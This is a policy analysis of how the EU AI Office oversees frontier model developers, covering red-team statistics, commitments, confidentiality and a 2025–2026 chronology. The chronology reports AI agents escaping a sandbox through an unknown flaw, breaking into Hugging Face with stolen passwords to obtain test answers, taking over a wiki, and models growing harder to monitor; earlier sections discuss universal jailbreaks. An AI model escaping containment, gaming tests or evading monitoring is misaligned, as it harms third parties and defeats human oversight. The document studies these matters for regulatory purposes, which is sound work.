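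The last group of questions covers what happens when a safeguard fails. How would the company notice, and how long would that take? Can the engineer on duty at the weekend switch off a feature without a manager's approval? Does the company search its records for earlier uses of the same technique? Under the Code, a serious incident or a near miss can oblige the company to revise its Model Report. An official can ask for the record of the last failure to see how long each step took.

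### A worked example: 300 failed attacks

Suppose a provider tells the AI Office that all 300 of its red-team attempts to get past its misuse filter failed. An official asks how high the filter's real failure rate could still be.

Assume first that every attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

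(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. With 300 attempts, the upper bound is about 1 percent.

That is a weaker result than "all 300 failed" suggests. A filter that lets through one attack in 200 would still block all 300 attempts about 22 percent of the time. If the true rate is 1 percent, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding within 69 attempts, which a simple program could make in minutes. To bring the bound down to 0.1 percent, the company would need about 3,000 attempts, all unsuccessful.

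Even the 1 percent figure depends on the attempts being independent, and red-team attempts often aren't. A tester often tries a single idea in many wordings, and a filter that catches one wording will probably catch the others. If the 300 attempts were ten ideas in 30 wordings each, then in the extreme case where all wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the company has in effect made ten attempts, and the upper bound is about 26 percent.

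Most cases fall between these extremes. A rough correction from survey statistics divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of wordings per idea and *r* is the correlation between their results. With 30 wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 attempts are equivalent to about 19 independent ones, and the bound is about 14 percent.

The five random samples in the Model Report might not reveal the problem. If the model's attempts were spread evenly across only ten ideas, five random samples would show about four different ideas on average, which looks reasonably varied.

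Scoring errors also raise the bound. If the company judged the answers with a program that recognises only half of the harmful ones, the true success rate could be 2 percent instead of 1.

The most serious problem is that real attackers adapt. The calculation treats attacks as random draws from a fixed collection, but an attacker who fails learns from the failure and tries something else. Attackers also share what works, and once someone posts a reliable method online, the success rate for everyone who copies it may be close to 100 percent, however rare the method was in the company's test. Even a large number of failed attempts with old methods doesn't put a limit on how well a new one will work.

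There is some evidence that determined outsiders find weaknesses that companies miss. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their filters. The testers found several weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks, which bypass safeguards for a wide range of requests. A staff member of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

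The official's follow-up questions might be these:

| Question | Document that would answer it |
|---|---|
| How many different methods did the 300 attempts use? | The full log, with the text and time of every attempt |
| Could the testers see why an attempt failed and try again? | Their instructions, and the order of attempts in the log |
| Did any earlier attempts succeed? | Results of all previous rounds, and the filter's change history |
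| Was this the filter that customers now face? | Version records for the test and the release |
| Who decided that an attempt had failed? | The scoring rules, and a sample for experts to score again |
| Has anyone got past the filter since release? | Monitoring records, outside testers' reports and paid bug reports |

The third question is easy to forget. A company may find 20 successful attacks in its first round, adjust the filter to block them, and then run the same attacks again. The second round would show that the filter now blocks those attacks, but it would provide very little evidence about whether it blocks new attacks.

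If the log shows that the testers tried ten methods with no chance to adapt, and that the company adjusted the filter to those same methods, the company can reasonably claim only that the filter blocks those ten methods. A new test would give better evidence if skilled outsiders had several weeks to see how the filter reacts and change their approach. If they still failed, the AI Office would have much better reason to trust the filter, though it could not put a percentage on the filter's reliability.

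### Questions about procedures

Good tests and filters are of little use if nobody can act on bad results. Under the Code, a signatory may release a model only after determining that its risks are acceptable, and the Model Report must describe how the company reached that decision. In a dialogue, the official can ask for the names of those who approved the release and those who could have stopped it. The official can also ask whether anyone has ever used that power, and what happened next. A documented delay is better evidence than an organization chart that someone can stop a release, though a company that has never delayed one may have been well prepared.

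Commitment 8 of the Code concerns who is responsible for each risk. It divides the work into four responsibilities and describes an arrangement that is presumed adequate. Companies may organise themselves differently if they can justify it.

| Responsibility | Who has it in the Code's arrangement | A question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body | What did its members read before the release? |
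| Ownership | Executives who run research or products | Which of them is responsible for cyber-attacks? |
| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products | Did this person agree with the release? |
| Assurance | Someone such as the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate | When did this person last check that staff follow the Framework? |

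The executives who own the risks in this arrangement also run the parts of the company that benefit from a release. The chief risk officer is meant to balance them, but the Code does not require that this officer be able to stop anything. If the head of research can overrule the chief risk officer, an official will want to know how often that has happened.

Commitment 8 also covers resources and culture. The company must give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Code's signs of a healthy culture include anonymous surveys in which employees feel comfortable raising concerns, and internal complaint channels that people use. The AI Office can ask for figures from both.

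The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) focuses on the division of responsibilities because that most needs clarifying. The report draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and includes a detailed checklist. It gives officials something more concrete than the Code to work from and leaves companies less excuse for vague answers.

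### Models used only inside the company

A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before its release (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). Developers increasingly use such models to write code, run experiments and help build the next model, often with fewer safeguards than the public version has.

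It is not settled whether the AI Act covers a model that never leaves the company. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that it often does. The Act applies to providers that put an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Pistillo would exclude only systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, along with testing and development before internal use begins. But the own-use wording concerns AI systems. For general-purpose models, the same article mentions only placing them on the market, which a company arguably hasn't done with a model it keeps internal.

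The question became pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that a research model used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in, and argues that companies can't assume such models are outside the EU AI Act. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be.

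The AI Office can avoid some of this dispute by tying its questions to a model that is on the market. The Model Report must explain how the company developed the released model and whether the company plans to improve that model using other AI models. It must also describe any use of the released model in building, overseeing or testing models. An official can therefore ask which internal models wrote the training data, graded the safety tests or changed the training code, and who checked their work. A hidden fault in an internal model could spread to the released one in any of these ways.

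Charnock and colleagues propose a standard set of disclosures about internal use. They include models that are also available to the public, as long as the company uses them for sensitive work such as AI research, safety testing or the upkeep of its core systems. Their 15 questions cover capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance, and they give priority to four:

1. What worrying behaviour does the company monitor for, and how will it respond?
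2. In which important areas are the internal models more or less capable than the public ones?
3. What safeguards apply to the internal models?
4. What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

They recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's internal use changes significantly. The main argument for a fixed schedule is that internal models can change continuously without a release, so a company that reports only at launches may leave out months of risky use. Public summaries could stay general, while regulators and trusted outside experts would get the details in confidence.

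Developers are likely to object that the answers would reveal how they build their models and where their defences are weak. Confidential reporting addresses much of this concern. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that if competitors learn one company is devoting more computing power to internal research, they could feel pushed to do the same. They would keep such figures out of public reports where necessary.

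Verification is a bigger weakness. An outsider who can't see the internal systems can't easily tell whether the answers are true. Charnock and colleagues think that companies have little incentive to mislead, because their written statements could later be used against them. That seems optimistic, since a false statement can only hurt the company if someone discovers it. Answers to the fourth priority question are easier to verify than answers to the others. A company that says experts review 90 percent of training changes should have review records, and an official can ask to see a random sample of 50.

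### A public taxonomy of safety choices

Some answers in a dialogue will sound technical but depend on judgement, such as the choice to count refusals as successes. Another example is OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra after finding that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI treated the model's underlying alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as its developers intend, as the main safeguard. Better measurements could show how much monitoring had deteriorated, but deciding how much deterioration is acceptable would still require judgement.

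Martino Lena objects that companies currently decide which of these choices to disclose. Under the Code, companies are expected to justify some criteria, such as their risk tiers, but they have a lot of freedom to decide what is relevant and how much to explain. In November 2026 she proposed that the AI Office maintain a standard public list, or taxonomy, of the points in a model's life where someone has to make such a judgement. Each provider would then state what it decided at each point and on what principle, but the AI Office would not prescribe the answers.

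A standard list of headings is useful mainly because it makes companies easier to compare. If five companies explain how they score refusals and one does it differently, the AI Office can ask that company why. With today's free-form reports, an official might not notice the difference. A standard list also makes omissions easy to see, because a company that skips a heading leaves a blank.

Companies will probably object that this is more paperwork, and their lawyers may well settle on a few safe sentences and repeat them in every report. The boundary between technical and other choices is also disputable, since a statistician might call the treatment of refusals an ordinary question of measurement error. Companies could still describe their choices selectively. All of Martino Lena's examples come from public documents, so they show that the list would make known choices easier to compare,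 but not that it would reveal hidden ones.

The proposal seems worth trying on a small scale. Martino Lena wants to include the taxonomy in the next revision of the Code, but the AI Office could draft a short version now and use it as an agenda for dialogues. If the answers are boilerplate, officials can ask for notes from the meeting where the company made the choice.

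## How a dialogue ends and what becomes public

A dialogue can end in three ways. The AI Office may be satisfied with the answers, it may use a stronger power such as a request for information, or the provider may offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

If a provider's answers satisfy the AI Office, the Office doesn't have to tell anyone. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation requires a closing decision only for proceedings that the Commission has opened with a view to a fine. Neither the Regulation nor the Act requires a letter at the end of a dialogue. A provider that has heard nothing for six months can't tell whether the Office accepted its answers, turned to another company or is drafting a request for information.

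Some dialogues will probably end with the company making a change that isn't legally binding. Suppose an engineer admits that a filter doesn't cover the version of a model sold to business customers, and the company extends the filter within a week. The Office may see no need for a decision. But if the company quietly removes the filter a year later, it breaks no enforceable promise, and the Commission would have to show that the removal breached one of the Act's general duties.

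### How an offer becomes a legal duty

Article 93(3) of the EU AI Act describes the procedure for commitments in a single sentence, which contains three steps:

1. During a dialogue under Article 93, the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to take measures against a systemic risk at EU level.
2. If the Commission accepts the offer, it adopts a decision that makes the commitments binding.
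3. The Commission declares that there are "no further grounds for action".

If a provider makes an offer in a dialogue about its documents or about access to its model, the AI Office could open an Article 93 dialogue to receive it. Read literally, the provision on commitments covers only measures that address systemic risk, so it excludes a promise to improve a copyright policy. The Commission can reject any offer. The Act doesn't specify what makes an offer sufficient, how long commitments last, or who checks them.

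The Commission can request that a provider mitigate a systemic risk only after an evaluation, but it could accept a commitment before anyone at the AI Office has tested the model. This might save months, but it also weakens the Commission's bargaining position, because the provider knows that the Commission can't yet demand the same measure.

The consequences of breaking a commitment are less clear. The fine for ignoring a requested measure may not apply, because the provider offered the commitment itself. The Commission would probably argue that breaching a binding decision infringes the Act, which is a separate ground for a fine. It would be safer for the Commission to formally request the same measure, if the conditions for a request are met, and fine the provider if it still refuses.

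Lawmakers avoided this problem when they wrote the rules for AI systems, such as chatbots, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its provisions on commitments are much fuller:

| | Commitments about a model | Commitments about an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Reduce a systemic risk at EU level | Ensure compliance with the Act |
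| If the offer is inadequate | No stated procedure | The AI Office rejects it in a reasoned decision |
| Fine for breaking a commitment | Not mentioned by name | Mentioned by name |
| Publication of the decision | No duty in Article 93 | The AI Office must publish the names of the parties and the main content |

### When the Commission can reopen a case

Article 6(2) of the Implementing Regulation allows the Commission to reopen proceedings if information was false or incomplete, if the provider doesn't respect its commitments, if measures prove ineffective, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly at EU level. The list begins with "including", so other reasons may be enough.

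The article's reference to ineffective measures cites the paragraph on commitments, but the Commission requests measures under a different paragraph. This may be a drafting error. Read literally, the text allows the Commission to reopen a case if the risk remains, even when the provider has kept all its commitments.

A change in risk is likely to be the most useful ground for frontier models. A provider might promise a filter that works well in January, but by June someone might have published a reliable way around it, or the provider might have given the model new tools that make the old tests irrelevant.

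These rules leave a gap because Article 6(2) applies to proceedings that the Commission has opened and closed, and a dialogue often takes place before any proceedings exist. If the Commission accepts commitments at that stage, it has nothing to reopen and would have to start its first proceedings. The provider would then cite the declaration that there were no further grounds for action. That defence seems weak if the provider broke its commitments but stronger if only the risk has changed. The Commission could avoid the dispute by stating in the commitment decision when it may return to the case.

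### Two cases under the Digital Services Act

As of December 2026, no commitment decision under the AI Act is publicly known. The best guide is the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. The Commission enforces the DSA against the largest platforms and can make their commitments binding, although under that law companies offer commitments during formal proceedings.

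The first case was about TikTok Lite, a version of the TikTok app that launched in Spain and France in April 2024. Its rewards programme gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. The Commission was concerned that the programme could be addictive, especially for children, and TikTok had not submitted the risk assessment that the DSA requires before such a launch. On 22 April the Commission opened proceedings and warned that it intended to suspend the programme. TikTok suspended it voluntarily two days later.

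The case closed on 5 August, after 105 days. According to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024), TikTok promised to withdraw the programme permanently and not to launch another that would circumvent the withdrawal. ABC News' *TikTok agrees to withdraw rewards feature after EU raised concerns* noted that TikTok did not concede that it had broken the law. The Commission said it would monitor compliance, and Fortune (2024) reported that TikTok had confirmed withdrawing the programme.

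This promise was easy to check because anyone in Spain could open the app and see whether it still offered points. The promise not to circumvent the withdrawal takes more judgement to check, but a similar one would be valuable for AI models. Developers replace their models so often that a commitment about a single model might soon matter little. The Commission would want such a promise to cover renamed versions, retrained versions and successors with the same weakness.

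The case against AliExpress, an online marketplace, was larger and slower. The Commission opened proceedings on 14 March 2024 and accepted commitments on 18 June 2025, 15 months later. The European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress’ commitments under the Digital Services Act binding* (2025) describes promises in six areas. For example, AliExpress agreed to:

- bring in an outside specialist to look for "hidden links", which use fake listings to sell illegal goods;
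- verify the identity of sellers more strictly;
- label every advertisement;
- let researchers collect public data automatically.

The commitments last five years. A team inside AliExpress monitors them, and the company reports to an independent Monitoring Trustee, who reports to the Commission. The trustee's reports were due in November 2025 and after the first and second years, with an extra one if anything went wrong.

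Outsiders can't easily tell whether AliExpress has complied. The European Commission's public list of enforcement steps, last updated on 24 July 2026, shows no reopening of the case, which is mildly reassuring. But the list also has no entry for the trustee's November report.

On 20 July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for failing to properly assess and reduce the risk of illegal products on its site (European Commission, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The fine was not a penalty for breaking the commitments, which had left that part of the case open. It covered conduct until at least June 2025, according to Fortune (2026). AliExpress called the fine disproportionate.

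The IP Helpdesk's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over illegal product risks* (2026) adds that AliExpress had overestimated how well its detection and removal systems worked, and that illegal products could stay on sale for weeks. The Commission gave the company until 20 October 2026 to submit an action plan, and the 2025 commitments remained binding.

The Commission had settled mostly over features it could describe fairly concretely, such as labels, buttons and identity checks, but it imposed a fine over the company's judgement of its own safeguards. Commitments about a frontier model would often concern that kind of judgement, which is harder to describe. The case also shows that a settlement may cover only some of the Commission's concerns, so a provider should make sure the decision states exactly which ones it closes.

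Competition law has had a similar tool since 2004, but there the Commission must publish a summary of the proposed commitments and give outsiders at least a month to comment before making them binding.

### What outsiders can find out

Neither the AI Act nor the Implementing Regulation requires or forbids announcing a structured dialogue, so the Commission or the provider could disclose one. Under the DSA, the Commission issues press releases about requests for information, but its list of enforcement steps doesn't include the ordinary conversations that may come before them. If the Commission treats AI models the same way, outsiders will usually learn of a dialogue only when it leads to further action.

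Much of what a provider says in a dialogue will be confidential. *Article 78* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission, and everyone else involved in applying the Act, to protect trade secrets, source code, security interests and the effectiveness of investigations. Officials may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The provider can still publish its own answers.

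The duty does not prevent authorities from issuing warnings, and the Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement that protects it. The duty also does not apply to disclosures that EU trade-secrets law permits, such as an employee revealing wrongdoing to protect the public interest.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours trade secrets in practice, and that regulators need access on confidential but enforceable terms. For models, the Commission already has something close to this through its powers to request documents and access, but the public has no comparable access.

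People who live in the EU can also request documents from the Commission under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on public access. The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer. It must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security. It must also refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. If only part of a document is sensitive, the Commission must release the rest. An applicant who is refused can ask the Commission to reconsider, and then go to court or complain to the European Ombudsman.

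A request for the minutes of a structured dialogue would probably fail. In *EnBW* (C-365/12 P, 2014), a case about a cartel file, the Court of Justice allowed the Commission to presume that disclosure would cause harm, without examining each document. No court appears to have decided whether the same presumption applies to AI Act files, but the Commission has an obvious reason to claim it does. A request for only the dates of invitations might have a better chance.

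Even a commitment decision could remain private, since Article 93 does not require its publication. The DSA does require publication for commitments, but this can take time. MLex's *TikTok’s commitments under DSA published in EU’s Official Journal* (2026) dates the official notice of another TikTok settlement to 13 March 2026, 14 weeks after the Commission accepted the company's advertising commitments.

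### Whether secrecy hides weak bargains

If a settlement is private, outsiders can't tell whether the regulator agreed to good terms. Both parties may have reasons to accept weak ones. The provider avoids a finding that it broke the law, and a small AI Office can move its staff to the next case. Secrecy also makes it harder to notice regulatory capture, in which a regulator starts to serve the industry it supervises.

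Public terms can still be weak. Chapman (2025), in *Lessons From AliExpress' Binding Commitments Under EU's Digital Services Act*, welcomed the settlement but found several of the announced promises too vague to measure. AliExpress promised "a user-friendly option" for controlling personalised recommendations, for example, with no test of what counts as user-friendly. The promises about research data left key terms undefined, which gave the company room to turn researchers away. The announcement did not reveal whether AliExpress had also made more detailed promises in confidence.

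Chapman could make these criticisms only because the Commission had published the terms. An AI provider might similarly promise to "strengthen" its model's filter against cyber-attacks. In a much better promise, the provider would commit to extending the filter by 1 March to every version customers can use, then giving an outside team four weeks to attack it, and taking steps set out in advance if the team gets through. If the Commission did not publish the terms, outsiders could not tell which of these promises it had accepted.

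The best argument for secrecy is security. If officials learn of a prompt that gets past a model's biological-weapons filter, publishing it would help attackers until the provider fixes the filter, and perhaps for longer if the same prompt works on other companies' models. But this is mainly a reason to withhold the prompt itself. Officials could usually still disclose that the provider has promised a fix and when it is due, though occasionally even that would be too much, because people who hear of an unfixed weakness can go looking for it.

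A second argument is that companies are more open when they expect confidentiality. The European Commission's *Recital 167* links confidentiality to "trustful and constructive cooperation", but it means cooperation between authorities. The argument is plausible, since an engineer will probably describe a failed test more frankly if the description won't immediately become public. It is hard to know how large this effect is. TikTok and AliExpress both settled under a law that requires publication, so companies don't seem to need a secret decision to make a deal. The two companies might have admitted less, though, if the discussions had been public.

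### Publishing part of the result

A published summary looks like the best compromise. It could name the provider, the model and the kind of risk, and list the promised measures, their deadlines and the criteria for success. It would leave out anything that would help an attacker. If even the summary would be dangerous, the Commission could delay it until the provider has fixed the problem.

The AI Office must already publish something similar for commitments about AI systems. Without an equivalent practice for models, the public could read a company's commitments about its chatbot but not those about the underlying model, which would be hard to justify.

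The Commission could also invite public comments before accepting an offer, as it does in competition law. This would suit promises about staffing or how releases are approved better than an urgent repair, because the model might remain exposed while people commented.

If reports went to the scientific panel, its experts could read the full terms and judge whether a proposed test would detect the problem, which a summary might not allow. But the experts must protect confidential information, so the public would have to trust them. The panel could help by publishing a short opinion on whether the commitments match the risk, without the technical details.

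The European Parliament is another possible audience. Its *Aliexpress, Temu, Shein in the Spotlight* (2025) records that Commission officials updated a parliamentary committee on the AliExpress case a week after accepting the commitments. Members of Parliament can ask why the Commission settled, though few could judge the quality of a red-team test.

The simplest step would be for the AI Office to publish yearly figures on how many dialogues it opened and how each ended. These would show whether dialogues often lead to tests or commitments, or usually end with neither. Because there are so few frontier developers, a count of one or two might let people guess which company was involved, but the Office could combine several years of figures to make that harder.

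## Exchanges between the AI Office and developers, August 2025 to December 2026

The public record up to 6 December 2026 contains no confirmed structured dialogue under Article 92(7). It consists of informal exchanges, incident reports from companies and formal requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic. The spokesperson was commenting on reports of coming investigations and may not have meant to rule out a dialogue. The AI Office could also have held one without announcing it, since no rule requires it to do so.

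| When | Exchange | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 to July 2026 | The AI Office talks to providers about how to comply | Informal |
| July 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic tell the Commission about break-ins by their models | Incident report from OpenAI; form of Anthropic's notice unclear |
| 24 August 2026 | The AI Office questions more than 30 companies | Formal requests for information |
| September 2026 | The AI Office discusses two more incidents with OpenAI | Informal, possibly with one incident report |
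| By 9 October 2026 | The Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins | Formal requests for information |
| November 2026 | The Commission asks both companies for more details | Probably formal requests |

### The cooperative first year

The Commission could not use its powers over models until 2 August 2026, so every conversation before then was informal. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the supervisory approach of that year as "very cooperative". This is the companies' view, and they had little reason to complain while the Commission could not yet fine them.

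Some of these conversations took place in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, of companies that signed the Code of Practice. Shortly before enforcement began, Tech Policy Press reported that the taskforce had started meeting to help companies comply. Group meetings suit shared questions, such as how much detail a Model Report needs. But a company is much less likely to describe a failed safety test in front of its competitors, so the more revealing conversations were presumably one to one.

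The exchanges also covered cyber-attacks. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* warned that advanced AI can create working attack code in minutes or hours, at a fraction of the cost of human experts. In response, the Commission had "engaged" with AI providers, member states, industry and international partners.

In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil-society groups named Anthropic's Mythos as the leader among new models with dangerous cyber-attack abilities. Any talks between the Commission and Anthropic about Mythos in spring 2026 were necessarily informal.

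According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, some developers had not replied to the Commission's informal questions about how they complied with copyright rules, and others had not published the summary of training data that the Act requires. Until August, the Commission could do little more than repeat its requests.

### The break-ins at Hugging Face and three other organisations

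On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) sets out what was known at the time. OpenAI's researchers had been measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model could carry out cyber-attacks. They had switched off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity and had placed the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access.

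The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. The law firm Faegre Drinker says they also used stolen passwords. Fatimah (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident". According to Küsters in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, technical details presented at a security conference in August showed many copies of the models sharing their methods of attack. METR later investigated the incident independently.

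Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and, on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, a Reuters report by Foo published on 31 July, quotes an official who said that the two companies had informed the Commission "bilaterally before they become public". Hugging Face had already made the breach public when OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July, so the official presumably meant that OpenAI informed the Commission before that admission. The companies were still sending information, and the official said the Commission would see whether it needed "to follow up more formally".

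OpenAI's notice included an incident report to the AI Office. The official did not make clear whether Anthropic also filed one or only briefed the Commission. The difference matters because the duty to report serious incidents already applied.

The Commission was also preparing for enforcement. Fortune (2026) reported that it was adding 38 people to the AI Office to monitor AI companies. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced a secure tool through which people who work with providers can report possible violations, and a separate channel for businesses that build products on other companies' models. Both let the Office get information without relying on the provider's willingness to talk.

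### The first formal requests

The requests of 24 August were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company can be fined for answering a simple request falsely, but not for declining to answer. To penalize a company for not answering, the Commission must first demand the information by formal decision. The AI Act doesn't make this distinction, but Euractiv describes a similar sequence, in which the Commission would send a second request if a company didn't answer the first, and could impose a fine only after that.

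Accounts differ on who received which questions. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cites a Commission spokesman who said that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and training. Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, and that the safety questions went to certain developers of the "most advanced" models. The accounts could both be right, since Mätzler describes requests to model providers in general, with additional questions about Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk.

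Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission's safety questions covered how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure to stop people or an AI from stealing a model. She said the Commission also asked how much access companies give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

Most of these topics would also fit a dialogue under Article 92, but written requests are more practical when the Office wants to ask many companies similar questions.

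Virkkunen also said that not every provider had received a request, because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some of them in recent months. Those conversations took place largely or entirely before the Commission's powers began, so she was almost certainly referring to informal exchanges. Her remark suggests that a company can avoid a formal request by talking to the Commission early.

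That could be sensible, because the Office gains little by demanding an answer it already has. But an answer given in conversation is harder to compare with other companies' written answers. The Office also risks rewarding companies for being talkative when their safeguards are no better than anyone else's. Outsiders can't check, since Virkkunen didn't say which companies had received requests. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

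### Two incidents that outside researchers found

In September the AI Office learned more about OpenAI's agents, and much of what became public came from outside the company. According to TNW, the agents that took over the disused German wiki had used it for two months and written roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the agents. OpenAI confirmed the case on 5 September, but Reuters had established that its leaders had known about it for weeks.

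Press reports conflict on whether OpenAI filed an incident report about the wiki. TNW, citing Reuters, wrote that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed one. The Brussels Times also reported, in *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), that Regnier said the Commission had received an incident report and was in close contact with the company. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had not reported the wiki case.

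The outlets may have understood the same remarks differently, because Euractiv refers to the Commission's warning that reports are not a box-ticking exercise, which Regnier gave when he discussed the wiki. Regnier may have meant the earlier report on Hugging Face. OpenAI probably did file a report on the wiki, since two outlets attribute the confirmation to a named spokesperson. But Regnier would not give the date, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported the case without undue delay.

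The second incident concerned RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers reported in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal incident report.

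OpenAI may have had a defensible reason, because the Act is not very clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI reads the duty fairly narrowly. The informal contact was still useful because the Office could ask about RubyGems without first proving that OpenAI should have reported it.

These conversations covered future safeguards as well as past incidents. The Commission said it was in touch with OpenAI and other leading developers about planned changes to their alignment and control techniques. Informal exchanges can work well while safeguards are still unfinished, because a company may be more willing to change a design than to replace a finished system.

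### From volunteered documents to a possible investigation

On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the European Commission had formally demanded information about the break-ins from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel the same day. The experts discussed incidents in which developers had lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI.

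Virkkunen opened that meeting. She told the panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). The security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen again listed security, external evaluation and monitoring as subjects of the requests, without naming any company. She added that the Commission stood "ready to take all necessary steps" (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026).

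These subjects match the August requests, so the two speeches may not describe the questions about the break-ins. Stanciuc, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, gives a more specific account of the October requests, in which the Commission sought more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU.

On the day of the Dublin speech, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's summary of the Euronews report, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, and the AI Office sent formal requests because it judged those documents insufficient. TNW, which published Constantin's article, had not independently verified this. If the account is right, it is a rare public sign of how the Office judged answers it had received informally.

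A company's answer can be "insufficient" without being evasive. The company might send a good technical explanation of how its agents escaped but leave out who knew and when, because its lawyers were cautious or because nobody had asked. With a formal request, the Commission at least has to specify what it wants.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more. Uuk summarises a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, in which a spokesperson described questions on four points:

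- how many incidents had happened;
- where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response;
- what they knew about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The first question suggests the Commission was not sure it had heard about every incident, which is understandable because independent researchers had revealed two of them. The last question is about much more than the break-ins. If people can no longer follow a model's reasoning, a company has one less way to notice an escape before the model reaches someone else's systems.

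Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. People familiar with the matter said the proceedings could open that month or slip to January. Both companies had replied to the requests, and the Commission was still assessing the replies.

### Whether the Act covers internal tests

The break-ins all began in internal tests. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before they are placed on the market or put into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) points out that it is unclear how this wording applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems.

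Küsters, writing for the think tank cep, thinks the break-ins in the Hugging Face incident probably fall outside the Act's reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts testing before market release. OpenAI's unreleased research model played the leading role in the incident, which supports this argument.

The sentence about real-world testing doesn't clearly rule out this reading, even though the test ended inside Hugging Face's servers. The Act defines testing in real-world conditions as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. OpenAI had not planned to test anything on Hugging Face. A court could stretch the definition to cover an accident, but the wording suggests it means deliberate trials.

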